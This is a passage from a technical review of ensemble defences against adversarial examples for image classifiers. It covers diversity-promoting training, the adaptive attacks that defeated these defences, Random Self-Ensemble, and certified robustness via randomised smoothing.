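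They also found that an ensemble makes a better surrogate than one network. The linear model gives the same result if the surrogates share $u$ with the target and also have private parts. A perturbation computed on one outside network then needs a length of $3.16m$ to fool the ten-member ensemble, while one computed on ten outside networks needs $1.38m$. Averaging reduces the surrogates' private parts too, so the perturbation aligns more closely with $u$.

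Accuracy under transferred attacks depends heavily on the budget. In the same experiments, an MNIST ensemble that labelled 99.4% of unaltered digits correctly kept 85.7% accuracy under the best transferred attack at a budget of 0.1, but only 0.7% at 0.3. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical about transfer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they write that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, and that networks with the same architecture can differ widely internally if they start from different random weights. Both positions can hold if the weaknesses that networks share are large enough to exploit at large budgets but seldom include the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

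Other evidence shows the benefit of averaging away weaknesses that members do not share. *Multi-attacks* (2023) tested how many of 128 different images a single perturbation could push to chosen labels. With ensembles drawn from ten independently initialised CIFAR-10 networks, that number fell as the ensemble grew. This task is harder for the attacker than fooling one image at a time, so the result is weak evidence about robust accuracy.

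Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019 for the weakness that members share, and *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on it. They proposed that a data set contains both robust and non-robust features. People can recognise robust features, which survive small changes to the image. Non-robust features also predict the label, but a small perturbation can destroy or imitate them. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn both kinds. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained independently on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features. The shared weakness would then come from the data, and changing the random seed would not remove it.

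### What resampling can change

If that account is right, bagging mainly affects the private part. A non-robust feature that occurs in 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images appears in a bootstrap sample 500 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so nearly every sample contains it between 450 and 550 times. A network that can learn the feature from the full training set can almost certainly learn it from any sample. Resampling has more effect on features so rare that some samples miss them, but those features contribute little to accuracy.

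The earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation. Resampling added little to Strauss and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble, and even training members on entirely separate images did not protect Liang and Samavi's MNIST voting ensemble. Samples drawn from the same source share the same predictive features, even when they have no images in common.

In principle, training noise can affect the shared part. In the linear model, the slope of member $i$ is $w_i$, so Bishop's penalty is proportional to $|u|^2 + s^2$ and acts on both parts. For a given margin, it favours shorter weight vectors, which increase the distance to the boundary. This would help a single network as well as an ensemble, which is where Strauss and colleagues saw most of the benefit of noise.

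### Adaptive diversity promoting

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members that agree on the correct label but disagree about the wrong ones. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains all $K$ members together. Take member $k$'s output probabilities for a training image with label $y$, delete the entry for $y$, and scale the remaining vector to length 1. Call the result $\tilde F^k_{\setminus y}$ and collect the $K$ vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$. The diversity is

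$$\mathbb{ED} = \det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M),$$

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if they are mutually orthogonal and 0 if two of them coincide. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, H(\mathcal F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathbb{ED},$$

where $F^k_y$ is the probability that member $k$ gives the correct label, $\mathcal F$ is the average prediction and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads the probability. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct label, and nothing is left for the diversity term to act on.

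Their main setting had three members, ten classes, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Solving their equation for the optimum gives each member a probability of about 0.59 for the correct label. Each member splits the other 0.41 equally among three wrong labels that the other members don't use, at about 0.14 each. If an attacker pushed one member towards one of its wrong labels, the other two would then add no probability to that label.

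The penalty's weakness is that it depends only on the members' outputs on training images. It does not directly constrain how fast those outputs change when the image changes, or whether they change in the same direction.

Pang and colleagues reported that their ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 had 48.4% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. At 0.02, its accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 6.6%. These budgets are small, since 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255. Their ensemble also did slightly better on unaltered images, with an error rate of 6.56% against 6.78%, although its individual members did worse.

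### Gradient alignment

Kariyappa and Qureshi placed their penalty on the gradients instead. If $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the losses of two members, the cosine similarity of their gradients at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{CS}(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b) = \frac{\nabla_x J_a \cdot \nabla_x J_b}{|\nabla_x J_a|\,|\nabla_x J_b|}.$$

A value near 1 means that a perturbation which raises one loss will also raise the other. To discourage the worst pair, they would have liked to penalise the largest similarity, but the maximum is awkward for gradient-based training. They used a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss:

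$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\mathrm{CS}(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big).$$

Training minimises the members' average loss plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{GAL}$. The networks need the leaky ReLU activation function, because ordinary ReLU sets many gradient entries to zero, which makes the penalty less effective.

Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but five cannot all oppose each other, because the average pairwise cosine similarity among $N$ vectors is at least $-1/(N-1)$, which is $-0.25$ for five. If gradients of equal length reach this limit, they sum to zero. An attacker who uses their mean then has no direction to follow at the original image, even though misclassified images may be close by. A strong enough penalty could therefore cause gradient masking.

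Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against black-box attacks that rely on transfer. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ensembles of five small convolutional networks, under whichever of five transferred attacks did the most damage. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds perturbations made against other, fixed networks to the training data.

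| Training | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Gradient alignment penalty | 82.4 | 35.0 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9 | 59.9 | 38.6 |
| Both | 80.5 | 66.9 | 54.2 |

The penalty alone quadrupled accuracy at the smaller budget and barely changed it at the larger one. Training on perturbed images helped far more. Adding the penalty to that training raised accuracy by another 7 points at the smaller budget and nearly 16 at the larger, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.4 points.

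### Training members on each other's weaknesses

Yang and colleagues argued that neither penalty separates the weaknesses that matter, and proposed measuring them directly. Their method, DVERGE, first trains all members on ordinary images, then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick an image $x$ and, independently, a source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$. Pick a hidden layer $l$.
2. For each member $j$, search with PGD for an image that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x_s$ but looks like $x$ to layer $l$ of that member:

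$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

3. Train every other member $i$ to give this image its source label, by minimising

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i\big(x'_j,\, y_s\big).$$

To a person, $x'_j$ still looks like $x_s$, but member $j$ detects the non-robust features of $x$ in it. The other members learn to ignore those features. Unlike in adversarial training, each member may still rely on non-robust features of its own, which Yang and colleagues expected to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. Training takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

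They reported that DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between members and improved robustness to black-box transfer attacks, and that this robustness increased with more members. For white-box robustness, they recommended adding adversarial training. The linear model suggests why this would be necessary. Even with no transfer between them, three members would be only 1.7 times as far from the boundary as one.

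A method of 2021 called TRS added a condition on smoothness. As *LOTOS* (2024) summarises it, misaligned gradients are not enough, and the gradients must also change slowly as the input moves. The reason follows from a standard bound. If the gradient of $L_j$ changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$, then

$$L_j(x+\delta) \le L_j(x) + \nabla L_j(x)\cdot\delta + \frac{\kappa}{2}|\delta|^2 .$$

If $\delta$ follows the gradient of another member, $L_i$, and the two gradients are orthogonal, the middle term is zero, but the last one can still be large. Misaligned gradients at the original image therefore limit transfer only if $\kappa$ is also small. TRS penalises both gradient alignment and large $\kappa$, using a heuristic that *LOTOS* reports outperformed earlier methods. Keeping $\kappa$ small also works against gradient masking, because a gradient that changes slowly remains useful to an attacker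 over several steps.

### What stronger attacks left

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including three ensembles, and circumvented all of them. Most had already been tested against some kind of adaptive attack.

The first was ADP, which Pang and colleagues had tested with ten PGD steps of a tenth of the budget each. This was almost the same as Strauss and colleagues' eight steps of an eighth of the budget each, and was open to the same problem with reversals. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the published networks at a budget of 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages.

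| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from an image far from the original that the ensemble already mislabels, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. PGD starts at the original image and moves outwards, so the two attacks tend to get stuck on different images. The largest single drop, 22 points, came from changing one number in the original attack.

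Tramèr and colleagues also pointed to warning signs in the original results. One was that the diverse ensemble, ADP, seemed more robust than an adversarially trained model, at 30.4% against 27.8%, but those figures come from two different attacks. In Pang and colleagues' tables, ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8% under BIM but trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD, so this warning sign was weaker than it looked. The final result of 0% does not depend on this comparison.

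The second ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, each member learns to predict one digit of it, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted digits. Since the members solve different problems, the designers hoped that perturbations would not transfer between them. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image uniform grey, which limits robust accuracy to 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation applied a logarithm after a sigmoid function, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed both and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. When they targeted each wrong label in turn, with five random starts, accuracy fell below 5%.

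The third, EMPIR, took a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their weights and activations with very few bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities, attacked the average with 100 steps of PGD, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the majority vote. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation, which used 40 steps, had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget three times as large.

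Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that averaging is not quite the right target for a majority vote, because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three members, but the simple attack worked anyway. They concluded that none of the three papers had shown diversity to provide the robustness reported, though they did not claim that diversity is worthless. In 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues still described ADP as effective, six years after its accuracy under attack had fallen to zero.

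### The multi-scale ensemble of 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the most ambitious later claim. It reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

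The members of their ensemble are layers of a single network. The input becomes a stack of copies at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour. A separate linear classifier predicts a label from each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when a perturbation makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly classify it as a dog.

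They designed a rule called CrossMax to combine the layers. It is meant to stop one extremely confident layer from deciding the result, as can happen under averaging. It works on the score $Z_{ic}$ that layer $i$ gives to class $c$.

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that every layer's favourite class has score 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives to that class.
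3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score across the layers, and choose the class for which it is largest. For separate networks, use the median instead.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten separately trained ResNet18 networks, CrossMax was 17 times as accurate under attack as ordinary averaging at a perturbation budget of 6/255. The test used the first two attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set of tuning-free attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the full set as four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients.

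In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original evaluation could find errors that exist. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every input had a wrongly classified neighbour within reach, then ran the original attack on the modified network. The attack found such a neighbour for only 60% of the inputs. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, most of which came from the random changes to the input.

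Their own attack used known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, attacked that version, and applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
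| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

When the attack left out CrossMax but the defence still used it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a further 21 points. CrossMax takes the third-highest score for each class, which comes from a single layer, and that layer changes with the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this as a moving target for the attacker, but it also makes the gradient at one step a poor guide to the next. The seventeenfold gain in their ten-network test may therefore be partly or wholly gradient masking. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with an attack on the mean.

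The final figures are based on 100 images, so their standard error is about 3 points, which is small compared with a drop of 51. A more important limit is that the adaptive attack did not test the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims, because those models were not public. Zhang and colleagues used the published code to train the models they attacked.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.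 They now save the perturbed images to disk and check them with a separate program, which is an easy precaution for any evaluation.

Fort also gave a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers, under correctly bounded attacks. He added that some of the successful perturbations changed what people saw. At a lecture, most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road. If the true label changes within the budget, it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error. But Fort showed only two such images, both small and blurry enough for a budget of 8/255 to change what people saw, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the new class. Even at 20%, the defence would have lost more than half of its claimed robustness.

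### Ensembles against transferred perturbations

There is stronger evidence that diversity helps against attackers who cannot compute gradients through the ensemble. It comes from Kariyappa and Qureshi's table and from quite different ensembles. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) trained each member on images altered in a different way, for example by rotation, shifting or compression, using 22 such changes for CIFAR-100. This reduced the transfer rate of perturbations by 25.82% on average. The paper's white-box test used only the single-step FGSM against a majority vote, so it provides little evidence about attackers who know the ensemble.

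Transferred perturbations succeeded 46% of the time on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, against *CEAR* (2026), an ensemble that combines empirical and certified defences. They succeeded 60.1% of the time against an earlier ensemble and 96.6% against a single network with noise at prediction time. The reduction is substantial, but a 46% success rate is still a serious problem.

The source of the diversity also matters. *AdROD* (2026) defends object detectors for self-driving cars with an ensemble whose members differ in their weights and in the function they compute. An attack on stop signs succeeded 61.3% of the time when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the function varied, and 19.5% when both did. However, varying both also gave the lowest average precision of the three, at 0.424 compared with 0.544 for weights alone. Larger ensembles lowered the attack's success rate, with diminishing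 gains beyond ten members. The gains also diminish in the linear model, since $s^2/N$ is already small at ten members.

### Diversity on top of adversarial training

Combining diversity with adversarial training also gives gains that seem real, though smaller than the original claims. When Pang and colleagues adversarially trained their ensembles, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 was 36.2% with ADP and 32.8% without it. Both figures come from the ten-step attack that proved weak against ADP alone, so the 3.4-point difference could shrink or vanish under a longer attack.

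Caution is needed because adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds real errors, and a component that masks gradients can prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a defence that was not an ensemble and kept only the largest outputs in each layer of a network. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training, but a better attack reduced this to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

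More recent ensembles start from adversarial training and are usually tested with AutoAttack. *Two is Better than One* (2025) combines compressed networks in a setting that halves the number of parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reports 52.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 48.02% for one adversarially trained network, and slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.18% for the ensemble and 50.14% for the single network. The CIFAR-10 gain is close to the five points that Grefenstette and colleagues obtained by adversarially training two networks together instead of separately.

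*Learning from Peers* (2025) trains three ResNet-20 networks together with an added penalty. Adding this penalty to earlier ensemble methods also made them more robust. Much of the result still depends on how the loss weights unaltered and perturbed images. Giving unaltered images five times the weight of perturbed ones produced 89.14% accuracy on unaltered images, while the reverse gave the highest robustness.

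These gains are small compared with what single networks have achieved. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was about 73% in August 2024, judging from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's statement that their 78% was a five-point improvement. The record may have risen since. The leading models use adversarial training on a much larger scale than the small ensembles, so the gap does not measure how much voting helps. The leading models' figures have also held up better. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks against the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and lowered their accuracy to at most 0.99 points below the AutoAttack result.

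## From 2018: Gaussian noise at prediction time, and certificates

Attacks can only give upper bounds on robust accuracy. From 2018, researchers also obtained lower bounds by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of each input at prediction time and taking a vote over the classifier's outputs. For some inputs, this vote comes with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the result. Adding noise only during training gives no such proof, even with an ensemble.

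### Random noise against a chosen perturbation

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ pixel values has a typical $\ell_2$ length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. The linear argument behind FGSM implies that an attacker's perturbation of the same length can move a linear score about $\sqrt d$ times as far as the noise typically does. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, where $d = 3072$.

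The error rate of a linear classifier in noise reveals how close its decision boundary is. If the boundary lies at distance $D$, the noise causes an error only when its component towards the boundary exceeds $D$. This happens with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. Hence

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. Its decision boundary is 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54. A classifier can therefore get 99% of noisy copies right and still fail on a chosen perturbation less than a twentieth as long as the noise.

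Training with noise lowers $\mu$ and so moves the boundary farther away, but the distance grows slowly as $\mu$ falls. Cutting the error rate in this example a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.37. Doubling the noise level at which the classifier still has a 1% error rate doubles the distance, so making the classifier tolerate stronger noise helps more than further reducing its errors under weak noise.

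Ford and colleagues found that neural networks roughly follow the same formula, even though they are not linear. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, they measured the noise level at which a network reached a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training each improved both measures, but noise mainly improved tolerance of noise, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. They concluded that training with noise moderately improves adversarial robustness. This supports the direction of the 2017 result for single noise-trained networks, though not necessarily its size.

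Even tolerance of noise is hard to learn. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier with error rate $\mu$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\mu = 22.5\%$, this bound is 0.11.

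Ford and colleagues also proposed measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check on new defences. They had found that several defences known to rely on gradient masking did no better in such noise than an ordinary network. The check is of little use for an ensemble trained on noisy images, because that training alone would let it pass.

### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, made an ensemble out of one network. They inserted a layer that adds fresh Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, and kept these layers active both in training and at prediction time. To classify an image, they ran it through the network $n$ times with different noise and averaged the output probabilities:

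$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{\epsilon_j}(x).$$

Each draw $\epsilon_j$ gives a slightly different classifier, so the method needs no more memory than a single network. Training minimises the average loss over the noise, although the defender uses the averaged prediction. Because $-\log$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[-\log p_\epsilon(x)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[p_\epsilon(x)\big],$$

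with $p_\epsilon(x)$ now standing for the probability of the correct label. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the average.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues added noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the input and 0.1 before later layers, and averaged 50 passes through a VGG16 network. They attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, in which a larger constant $c$ gives more weight to causing a misclassification and less to keeping the perturbation small. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

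| Defence | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.03$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27.0 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Training noise and a modified activation function | 75.1 | 47.9 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.0 | 86.1 | 67.2 | 34.8 |

These figures are not directly comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed $\varepsilon$, because the constant $c$ is not a perturbation budget. FGSM training was also a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues reported that their method was slightly less robust than the stronger PGD version of adversarial training, but that PGD training took about ten times as long.

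They also tested the noise separately in training and prediction. Adding it only at prediction time cut accuracy to about 20% even without an attack, because the network had not been trained with it. Adding it only in training gave lower accuracy under weak attacks than adding it in both. Averaging 50 passes instead of using one raised accuracy by about 8 points under weak and moderate attacks, but lowered it under the strongest. Once a perturbation makes most noisy passes wrong, averaging makes the final prediction more likely to be wrong, as Breiman's account of voting predicts. On unaltered images, ten passes gave nearly all the benefit of averaging.

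Fresh noise makes the gradient random, but an attacker can average out the randomness by drawing $m$ noise vectors, computing the loss of the averaged probabilities and differentiating it. The gradient has the same formula as for an ordinary ensemble, with noise draws in place of members. The random error in the estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so a hundred draws leave a tenth of the error of a single draw. Liu and colleagues, who designed the defence, gave their attacker knowledge of the randomisation and changed the attack's objective to account for it. Their figures are still upper bounds on robustness, obtained with one kind of attack that they chose themselves.

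Other tests of noise at prediction time used weaker attackers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh compared four randomised defences on ImageNet and were surprised that the simplest, adding noise only to the input, did best. However, they computed the perturbations against the undefended network, so the result does not show how well input noise withstands an adaptive attack.

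Liang and Samavi added noise at prediction time to their vote among 50 networks. On MNIST, the noise raised accuracy from 22.2% to 72.2% against perturbations combined from attacks on three of the networks, but lowered it from 90.5% to 86.0% against attacks on one. On CIFAR-10, where they used much weaker noise, it made almost no difference. They intended the noise to obscure the attacker's search, which is a form of gradient masking. They never attacked the noisy vote of all 50 networks.

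### Randomised smoothing

In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues proved a robustness guarantee for a vote over noisy copies of an input, and Li and colleagues soon improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best guarantee possible without further knowledge of the classifier.

Take any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

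$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ chooses label $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A > p_B$. Then $g(x+\delta) = A$ for every perturbation with $|\delta|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two labels, where $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

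1. Fix a perturbation $\delta$. It shifts the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$, but the two clouds of noisy points overlap. With $|\delta|_2 = \sigma$, for example, they share about 62% of their probability.
2. Among all classifiers that choose $A$ with probability $p_A$ around $x$, find the one that chooses it least often around $x+\delta$. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
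3. Around $x+\delta$, the worst-case classifier still chooses $A$ with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - |\delta|_2/\sigma\big)$.
4. This exceeds one half exactly when $|\delta|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, so label $A$ keeps its majority.

This is the formula for the distance to a linear boundary, with $\mu = 1-p_A$. For a linear classifier, the radius is the exact distance to the boundary, and smoothing does not change the predictions. For any other classifier, the prediction of $g$ is guaranteed not to change within the radius, but the prediction of $f$ might.

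The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of about 14, while $p_A = 0.90$ gives a certified radius of 0.32. The formula for the radius does not include the number of pixels, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate stronger noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which allows larger radii.

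The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy inputs well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing an ordinary classifier usually performs poorly for this reason. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation as the noise added at prediction time. This training makes $p_A$ large, so that smoothing at prediction time gives a useful guarantee.

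### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate $A$.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often $A$ appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
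4. If the bound is above one half, return $A$ with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the first 100 were used to choose the candidate, and reusing them would bias the estimate in its favour. The certificate is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false radius for each image. It also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. An attacker who knew the random number generator's seed would know the noise in advance, and the probability calculation would no longer apply.

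Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, even if $f$ gives the same label to every possible input. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about $4.35\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the usual procedure cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

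An ordinary prediction needs fewer copies, because it only has to establish which label is most probable. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. A perturbation within the certified radius cannot change the label that $g$ assigns, but it can make the procedure abstain by bringing the top two labels close to a tie.

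Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results for 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
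| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

With a radius of 1.0, the attacker could change 100 pixel values by 25 out of 255, or 1,000 by 8. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. *Position* (2025) reports in its review of smoothing methods that certificates of this kind have performed better than those derived from differential privacy.

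### Why training noise alone gives no certificate

An ensemble trained with noise but used without it is a fixed function of the input. Its accuracy on noisy copies of $x$ does not guarantee a correct answer at any particular point near $x$. For example, an ensemble could be right everywhere except in a tiny ball centred 0.1 away from $x$. Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions almost never lands in the ball, so $p_A$ is practically 1, but an attacker who finds the ball succeeds every time.

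Smoothing removes this weakness because no single point has much influence on the vote. If the attacker moves the input to the centre of the ball, nearly all the noisy copies fall outside it and receive the correct label. A vote among ten or fifty members lacks this protection when they all receive the same unaltered point, because they can all be wrong there.

A fixed ensemble can still be certified in other ways. The exact attack on decision trees proves robustness when it shows that no perturbation within the budget succeeds, and other methods bound how far a network's outputs can move. These proofs require access to the classifier's internal structure, and training with noise does not supply them. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) observes that earlier proposals for diverse ensembles were evaluated with existing attacks and offered no certificates.

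### Averaging members before smoothing

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises that the smoothing theorem applies to any classifier without modification. An ensemble can therefore serve as the base classifier. Its members together give each noisy copy of the input one label, and the vote over noise counts these labels. Liang and Samavi applied the theorem to their majority vote in this way, but they defined the defended classifier as the members' vote on a single noisy copy. That vote remains random, and the guarantee covers only the label that wins over many copies.

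Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explained why an ensemble can be a better base classifier than one network. Consider the margin, which is the score of the leading label minus that of a rival. Noise on the input makes the margin vary, and the base classifier gives the leading label whenever the margin stays positive against every rival. Averaging the scores of $k$ similar members leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies the variance due to the noise by

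$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k} = \zeta + \frac{1-\zeta}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between two members' responses to the same noise. This is the variance formula for bagging again, applied to noise on one input instead of to different training sets.

If there are two labels and the margin is Gaussian with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$, then $p_A = \Phi(M/s)$ and the certified radius is $\sigma M/s$. The next table uses $\sigma = 0.25$, $\zeta = 0.4$ and a single member with $p_A = 0.90$.

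| Members | Variance relative to one member | $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

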